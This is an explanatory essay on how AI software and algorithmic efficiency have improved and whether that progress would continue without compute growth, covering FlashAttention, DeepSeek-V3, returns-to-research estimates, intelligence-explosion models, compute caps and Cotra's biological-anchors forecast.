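In a test on a version of GPT-2, the recalculation raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Judged by FLOP alone, the program would look slightly worse, even though it runs almost six times faster. Conversely, Dao and colleagues note that many approximate versions of attention save FLOP but no time.

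The speedup for a whole training run depends on the baseline. GPT-2 trained up to three times faster than with common software, but BERT trained only 15% faster than the existing speed record.

### New chips and fewer bits

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the speed again by dividing the work better among the chip's processors. It reached only 35% of the rated speed of Nvidia's next chip, the H100, so Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) redesigned it as *FlashAttention-3*. The B200 required another redesign, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026).

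| Version | Chip | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | up to 71% |

The B200 multiplies matrices twice as fast as the H100, but it is no faster at computing the exponentials that softmax needs. For a typical block of attention, the multiplications and the exponentials now take 1,024 clock cycles each, so it is harder to fit either one within the time the other takes. Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to other parts of the chip.

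At its best, FlashAttention-4 on a B200 does about seven times as many FLOP a second as FlashAttention-2 on an A100, but the B200's rated speed is also about seven times higher. Three years of difficult engineering therefore left utilisation, the share of rated speed achieved, about the same, although the new chips would have been much less useful without that work. Utilisation also has little room to rise, since it can't pass 100% and even large matrix multiplications reach only 80–90%.

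Engineers can also store each number in fewer bits. This saves memory and lets a chip with suitable circuits do more operations per second, but the coarser rounding can spoil the results. With FlashAttention-3, switching from 16 bits to 8 raised the speed on an H100 from 740 to almost 1,200 trillion operations per second.

Precision can't fall below one bit, so even if every halving doubled the speed, going from 16 bits to 1 would give only a 16-fold speedup. Real gains are smaller. The B200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that the softmax step masks this advantage. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports a speedup of at most 2.13×. These gains also depend on new hardware, because older chips without low-precision circuits can't do the faster arithmetic.

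### Splitting a model across many chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers put different layers on different chips or divide a single layer among several. They also train many copies of the model on different text and keep combining what the copies have learned. All of these methods make chips exchange data and wait for each other, and the waiting tends to get worse as clusters grow.

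A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed utilisation figures for well-known training runs. Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, and PaLM reached 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022. Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on 16,000 chips in 2024, and Llama 4 reached 39% on 32,000 in 2025. An AI model wrote most of the comment, so the figures may contain errors. If they are right, most of this engineering work has kept utilisation from falling as clusters grew. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would give a one-time 2.5-fold speedup in training.

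Byrnes guesses that all such optimisation might improve a hasty first version of a program by 20×, and perhaps by 3× if engineers had already worked on the program for months. Both figures assume that the chips and the training setup stay the same.

### Memory and long inputs

While a Transformer generates an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. With a long document, this store can fill a chip's memory. A Transformer also runs attention in many parallel units called heads, and each head originally had its own keys and values.

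Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, makes all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 64 heads stores a 64th as much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites the original test, in which the time to produce a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training took about as long as before and predictions became slightly worse. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality by sharing keys and values among small groups of heads or by storing them in compressed form.

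Developers also save compute by training mostly on short passages and adapting the model to long ones near the end. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's training chip-hours on this step, which let the model handle up to 128,000 tokens at once.

Byrnes thinks methods for long inputs are probably very important but doesn't know how to quantify their effect. One difficulty is that they can make new tasks possible. With FlashAttention, a Transformer beat chance for the first time on Path-X, a test with inputs of 16,000 tokens. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined because there is no earlier success to compare it with.

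### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at doing many simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

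The Transformer also suits GPUs, since most of its work is matrix multiplication and it can process tokens in parallel during training. Suiting the hardware saves time but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer also needed far fewer FLOP than the LSTM, so its advantage didn't come only from suiting the chips.

GPUs may still have helped the Transformer indirectly, because fast training on them gave researchers a reason to put more work into improving Transformers than LSTMs. Hooker acknowledges it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Part of the fit between Transformers and GPUs also came later, with FlashAttention, five years after the Transformer.

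Software also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct the design of hardware. Nvidia's B300 chip computes exponentials twice as fast as its predecessor, the B200. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers may make other methods look worse than they are. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which makes it harder to find out whether the design is a good idea. Software progress can therefore depend on which kinds of chips exist as well as on how many there are.

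### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the US export controls of October 2022. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with compressed keys and values, and DeepSeek trained it partly with 8-bit numbers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

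The number of hours is plausible, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used ordinary scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s.

V3 saved chip-hours mainly by needing fewer FLOP, and better utilisation doesn't seem to explain this elevenfold difference. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 uses 11 times as many. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual approximation its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 340 trillion a second on each chip. That is roughly a third of the H100's rated 16-bit speed and slightly less than Llama 3.1 achieved. The engineering made the saving in FLOP usable, because a mixture-of-experts model has to send a lot of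 data between chips, and the H800's connections are slow.

DeepSeek's own report excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data from the stated cost of V3. In testimony to the US Congress, Gregory Allen put the number of earlier experiments in the hundreds. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), cites reports he couldn't confirm that the company had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was arguing for tighter export controls. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 50,000 chips for a year would cost about $880 million, or nearly 160 times the stated cost of V3.

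It's also unclear how much the chip shortage caused the engineering. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. It adds that the efficiency gains may come from the company's access to compute before the controls, including a cluster of 10,000 A100s. Amodei doubts that the controls were the main reason for the innovations. V3 is good evidence that a company can train a strong model with a modest final run, but not that it can develop one with few chips.

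### Compute multipliers and double counting

Amodei uses "compute multiplier" for any idea that makes a given result cheaper. With a 2× multiplier, a company might reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×, and he guesses that costs now fall about 4× a year. He counts ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips as multipliers, and notes that new generations of hardware also lower costs.

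Byrnes objects that this probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips at 60% utilisation, which do the work of 6,000 fully used ones. It buys 10,000 more, but the larger cluster spends more time exchanging data, and utilisation drops to 40%. The company now has the equivalent of 8,000 fully used chips. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which raises the figure to 12,000.

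The engineers can claim a multiplier of 1.5×, but their work is already included in the doubling of the company's usable compute from 6,000 to 12,000. Anyone who multiplies the two figures will report a threefold gain when the real gain was twofold. Byrnes sees the same problem when a new chip supports lower precision and engineers adapt the software to use it. If the result is 1.3 times cheaper, outsiders will already have counted that gain as better hardware.

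Byrnes was also suspicious of the size of Amodei's estimate. A gain of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000-fold in seven years, while Byrnes puts progress in core algorithms since 2018 at less than 10-fold. A commenter replied that Amodei had given 4× only as the current rate. Byrnes accepted the correction to his wording but still found it hard to believe that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find.

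Amodei's way of counting makes sense for a company. Without the engineers, the company in the example would have to buy another 10,000 chips, for a total of 30,000, to do the same work. His essay is about the cost of training a model of a given quality, so every saving counts. He adds that companies spend the savings on training better models. But a forecaster would be wrong to treat his 4× as a measure of software progress and multiply it by the growth in training compute.

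### A cheaper GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat combines all these gains and matches GPT-2 for $73, whereas the original cost about $43,000 to train. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours. Seven years later, nanochat took three hours on eight H100s. The number of chip-hours fell 224-fold, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3.

The factors in Byrnes's tentative split of this roughly 600-fold saving multiply to 600 (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8).

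| Factor | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | A measured trend of 30% a year, extended over seven years |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Guess |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | Guess |

Only the total comes from the two training runs; the hardware factor is an average trend, not a comparison of the two chips. If that factor is right, software of every kind contributed a combined gain of about 100-fold, or slightly less than 2× a year.

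The other three factors could be quite different from Byrnes's estimates. In the 2026 experiment, new recipes and data together gave a gain of only about 15× over old ones, compared with 40× in Byrnes's split. If the 15× figure is right and the hardware factor stays the same, optimisation would have to supply almost 7× to reach the total of 600×. But one commenter doubted that optimisation could have helped much, because Google's chips already ran close to their rated speed on simple multiplication, while modern GPUs manage about 60%. The experiment used different models and tests, so it can't determine the split. Running nanochat on the same eight chips with either GPT-2's original data or its original design could give better numbers.

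## Whether software would keep improving if computing power stopped growing

Nanochat's $73 cost covers only one training run, and much of the research behind its methods used far more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, existing methods would still work. How quickly researchers would find new ones, if at all, depends on how much computing power their research needs.

### From an idea to a training run

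An improvement usually passes through four stages. Somebody has an idea, tries it on small models, tries it on larger ones, and then uses it in a major training run. The first two stages need little computing power, but many ideas fail at the third. Epoch AI's Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer who skips the larger tests risks spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run that contains a harmful change.

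Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development compute budget in 2024. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the final runs, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These assumptions give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, which is under a quarter of the budget even at the high end.

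Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

| Company | Yearly R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
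| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, as well as running experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Z.ai, though behind the frontier, both spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying what worked for others has not removed the need to test. Copying might still be expected to reduce the number of experiments a company needs, but of the two, only MiniMax's figure fits that idea.

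These budgets show that developers find experiments worth paying for, but not that research needs a growing supply of them. If computing power stopped growing, OpenAI would still have all its current chips and could keep running experiments on them every year.

### How much compute past innovations used

Barnett found that half of 36 pre-training innovations could have appeared under a cap at GPT-2's training compute. For each innovation, he added up the compute of every model that researchers trained for the paper introducing it, including ablations. The total was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the Transformer, on a single machine with eight GPUs, and about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for FlashAttention.

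Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Many of these only change how a computer carries out a calculation, so researchers could check them in a few training steps. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing the data held in memory during training among chips, used negligible FLOP but about as much hardware capacity as 50 H100s. Barnett therefore also considered a cap on hardware, and found that a limit of eight H100s would again have allowed about half of the innovations.

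His totals understate the computing power the research used. They omit failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later studies showing that the innovation still worked in larger models. They also exclude post-training and anything that companies kept secret. But researchers under a cap would probably run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner.

The compute used to develop new innovations, excluding those that used almost none, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.4. FLOP per dollar has improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers are spending more as well as getting cheaper chips. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Either researchers are running out of ideas they can test with little compute, or they are using more compute because they have it, and Barnett's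 data can't be used to tell which.

Even the 2028 figures are 10 to 100 times smaller than the resources used in the largest training runs of 2025. A leading laboratory could run many such projects even if its stock of chips stopped growing. It is harder to estimate how much each further year of research would achieve.

### Returns to research

Studies of this question often use a returns parameter, r. Each doubling of the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by about 40% if r is 0.5.

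Suppose research effort has been tripling every year. All past effort then adds up to about 11 months of work at the current pace. If effort stays at that pace, the cumulative total doubles in 11 months, doubles again in the next 22, and again in the next 44. If r is 1, software efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort does. It rises about 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if effort had kept tripling. Software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls every year.

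The calculation changes if AI systems do the research, because better software then lets the same chips do more of it. Suppose the amount of research that AI systems do on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to software efficiency, and that efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of effort then multiplies the AI workforce by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, the workforce more than doubles, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

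For example, if the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and r is 1.5, the next two take about 4.8 and 3.8 months. If r is 0.7, they take about 8 and 11 months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the accelerating case, usually called a "software intelligence explosion", is plausible even with hardware held constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates one, with experiment compute held constant and AI research labour proportional to the level of software.

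According to Epoch AI's Ho, published estimates of r are very uncertain and range from below 1 to above it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. This method applies if software progress has been steady. They assume research effort has tripled every year, because staff at leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown about that fast. They also use the estimate that software efficiency triples every year, which makes r exactly 1.

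Other rates of software progress give very different answers:

| Software progress per year | r, if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.0 |
| 10× (Anson Ho's guess) | 2.1 |

Ho argues that many estimates of r are too low because they assume progress of 3× a year. But he also thinks they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, which makes r look too high. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, recent progress implies a lower r. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1, which determines whether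 progress would speed up or slow down.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

The parameter r treats research effort as a single quantity, but research requires both thinking and experiments. If hardware stopped growing while AI took over research, thinking would become abundant, but computing power would still limit experiments. Whether software kept improving would then depend on how well the extra thinking could replace experiments.

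Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by designing them better. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers help at first but can achieve only so much with a fixed amount of compute.

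That limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, because compute would remain a bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute, and fitted two models. In the first, the input to research is compute itself. In the second, it is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, so each experiment needs more compute as those runs grow.

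| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two models disagree because they use different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, so compute appears to be a good substitute for people. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

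Neither result is secure, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but they could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. This applies especially to the estimates for near-frontier experiments, because the assumption keeps the number of these experiments constant.

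The result for compute is based on better data but depends on how the paper calculates prices. The paper describes its checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and researchers complements. Also, if compute alone were the right measure of the input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate.

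In Whitfill and Wu's theory, an explosion with fixed hardware is possible if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause one. They consider that fairly implausible.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers need to test ideas on models with a given level of capability, but not if they need to test them at nearly the scale of the largest run, because tests at that scale take the same number of FLOP whatever the software. AI systems doing the research might still get around this problem if they were better than people at predicting large-scale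 results from small tests. Khatri and colleagues have made such predictions for reinforcement learning.

Ho and Whitfill, two of the researchers who produced much of this evidence, write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues describe several possible tests. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams different numbers of staff and amounts of compute, though that would be expensive. It could run the same test more cheaply with AI agents instead of staff. More cheaply still, it could ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

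Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress could also be limited by how well people and AI systems can divide research among millions of virtual workers, coordinate it and combine the results. Many steps have to wait for earlier ones. If next month's experiment depends on this month's result, a million researchers can't run both today. Whitfill and Wu include a fixed penalty for parallel work, but Trammell thinks such models leave out the technology for dividing up work.

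Models of automated research often omit these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) covers only when AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves shortages of training and experiment compute to later research. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion could therefore be met even if a shortage of chips prevented one.

### Scale-dependent gains after a halt

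A halt would also stop the growth of gains that depend on larger training runs, even if researchers had enough compute for all their experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, in which algorithms improved 21,400-fold when training compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought converts these figures into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, so progress at fixed compute was roughly half as fast.

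The doubling times are calculated as if the gains took place between 2017 and 2025. Epoch AI's Ho gives an annual rate of 2.23× for a gain of similar size in the same research, which implies a period of about 12 years. Over that period, the doubling times would be about 10 and 20 months. Their ratio would still be about 2 to 1, because it doesn't depend on the dates.

The rate of software progress depends on the level of compute. According to the current version of the paper, progress in small models, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, was a little over a third as fast as at the scale of a notable 2023 model. Forethought adds that almost all of the improvement at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. "Half speed" is therefore a rough description of a period with an unusually large invention, and may be too optimistic for a period without one.

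An equation from Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version of the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until T grows. Under this formula, a large number of brilliant AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and be unable to use them.

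Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this is true. They point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were building ever larger models. If computing power stopped growing for a long time, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of it, as some academic laboratories already do. Estimates based on past progress would then be too low.

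Forethought also thinks a halt at 10²⁷ FLOP could leave researchers with either few or many good ideas left to discover. Progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than people believed, which is a reason to expect slower progress after a halt. But if each level of compute makes a different set of algorithms useful, the past is a worse guide to what remains undiscovered. Forethought suspects that larger scales offer more room for improvement, much as there is more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. No experiment supports this analogy yet.

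Much also depends on software gains other than pre-training algorithms. Forethought expects reinforcement learning for reasoning to depend strongly on scale, but says nobody has measured this properly. Improvements in data may depend less on computing power. Ho suggests developers could perhaps keep improving models by building better practice environments, without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider selecting better web text a one-time gain, but they think the supply of post-training data could grow more easily, partly because AI systems could help create it.

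### What this means for caps on training compute

Some people have proposed legal limits on the size of training runs to prevent dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Better software would gradually weaken any such limit. If efficiency rose 3× a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could after five years match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency rose about 1.7× a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, it could match a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

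The proposal also restricts AI research, which it acknowledges is controversial. Forethought argues that if past gains depended on growing compute, a cap would last longer than people expected and there would be less need to restrict research.

The opposite policy, which lets training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms, looks less promising on the same evidence. The *AI 2040* plan would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. But larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it.

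Barnett, by contrast, thinks that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He considers which innovations researchers could discover, whereas Forethought considers how much researchers would gain from using them. Both could be right, since researchers might invent the Transformer under a strict cap but get only a small part of its benefit.

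A cap on the size of individual runs is also much weaker than a halt in the growth of computing power. Under a cap, a company could still buy more chips every year and use them for more experiments just below the limit, or for reinforcement learning spread over several runs if the rules allowed it. Developers could also distil small models from existing large ones, which estimates based on pre-training algorithms don't cover.

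### If compute grows more slowly

A gradual slowdown in the growth of computing power is more likely than a complete halt. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates its effect using the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew exponentially.

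Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves through experiments alone:

growth rate of software efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Here λ measures how much progress more experiments bring, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and their ratio is the returns parameter r. If experiment and training compute grow together, slower compute growth reduces both sources of progress by the same proportion. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

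One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend suggests, a longer delay because more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

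To check their theoretical model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the theoretical model requires, with some levelling off in the largest AI models. They call the evidence limited, and it tests only the effect of training compute. The claim that software progress would slow in proportion to compute growth depends on assuming that experiment compute is the only input to research. That assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion.

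If human or AI researchers can do more with the same experiments, the delays would be shorter. If the model is right and compute stopped growing completely, the growth rate of software progress would gradually fall towards zero. Compute growth had not slowed at OpenAI by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company committed about $50 billion to compute for that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

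### Evidence from AI systems that do research

AI companies report that their systems already do a growing share of research work. All of these figures are self-reported, and most come from Cunningham and colleagues' review:

- Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
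- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- On a task that involves speeding up training code, Anthropic reported a gain of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026.

The last figure is weak evidence of how fast AI research as a whole is progressing. A program can measure speed automatically, which makes this kind of task unusually suitable for AI. The starting code must also have left a lot of room for improvement, whereas perfect utilisation would make large training runs only about 2.5 times faster. And if half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments, doing the coding 52 times faster would less than double the project's speed.

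In 2025, Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to look for better algorithms and reported a 1% cut in the time needed to train a language model. Skilled engineers had already optimised the training system.

Some evidence comes from outside the companies. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that required very high effort on about 8% of their working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

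METR also tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work on this problem costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found some improvements more cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run, but if they are typical, AI finds the easy improvements quickly and then makes little further progress.

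Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity figures to ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more compute or more people. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index. Progress sustains its own acceleration if this product is greater than 1:

r × (gain in research productivity per index point) × (index points gained from better software)

The last term is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in software efficiency, if better software raises capability as much as extra compute does. With r at 1, each index point would need to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when tools like it had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, they gained about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

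Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. The answer also depends on the rate of software progress. If software improves 10× a year instead of 3×, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% is enough. METR's survey figures would give only 2% to 4% per point, which is too little in either case. The calculation also assumes that software gains are the same at every scale. If algorithms need larger training runs to deliver their full benefit, the threshold would be higher.

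## How Cotra, Karnofsky and their critics put software into AI forecasts

Anyone who predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability has to assume a rate of software progress, and the assumed rate can move the date by decades. This was a problem for the most influential forecast of the early 2020s, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

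Like Moravec, Cotra started from the human brain. But she estimated the compute needed to train a model, not just to run one, and she treated software as a separate factor. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) breaks her method into parts that amount to four steps:

1. Estimate the training compute a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower that figure each year as algorithms improve.
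3. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.
4. Find the year in which the developer can afford what the model needs.

### How much compute a transformative model would need

Cotra's median estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Somebody making that estimate in 1980 would have got the same answer, because it doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, so she also had to judge how the methods of 2020 compared with the brain. She compared human-made machines with evolved ones, and AI models with animals of similar computing power. AlphaStar, an AI system that played the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. She settled on a model that needs ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶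 FLOP a second.

Her scaling rules gave such a model about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹³ training examples. The remaining unknown was the effective horizon length, H. This is how many seconds of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse, where one second means as much data as a person takes in during a second. Roughly,

training compute = 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H

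For predicting the next word, H is about 1 second. For scientific research, where it can take years to learn whether an approach works, H might be as high as a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra's full calculation used ranges instead of single values and came out about ten times higher.

Because H was so uncertain, she divided this approach into short, medium and long horizons. She added three other "anchors", based on the computation a brain does in 32 years of life, the amount of information in the human genome, and the computation all animals' brains did during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and a separate software forecast.

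| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest software gain by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× |

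The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

### Halving times and caps

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. They also reported that the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra didn't closely examine Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six areas, but her colleague Paul Christiano thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

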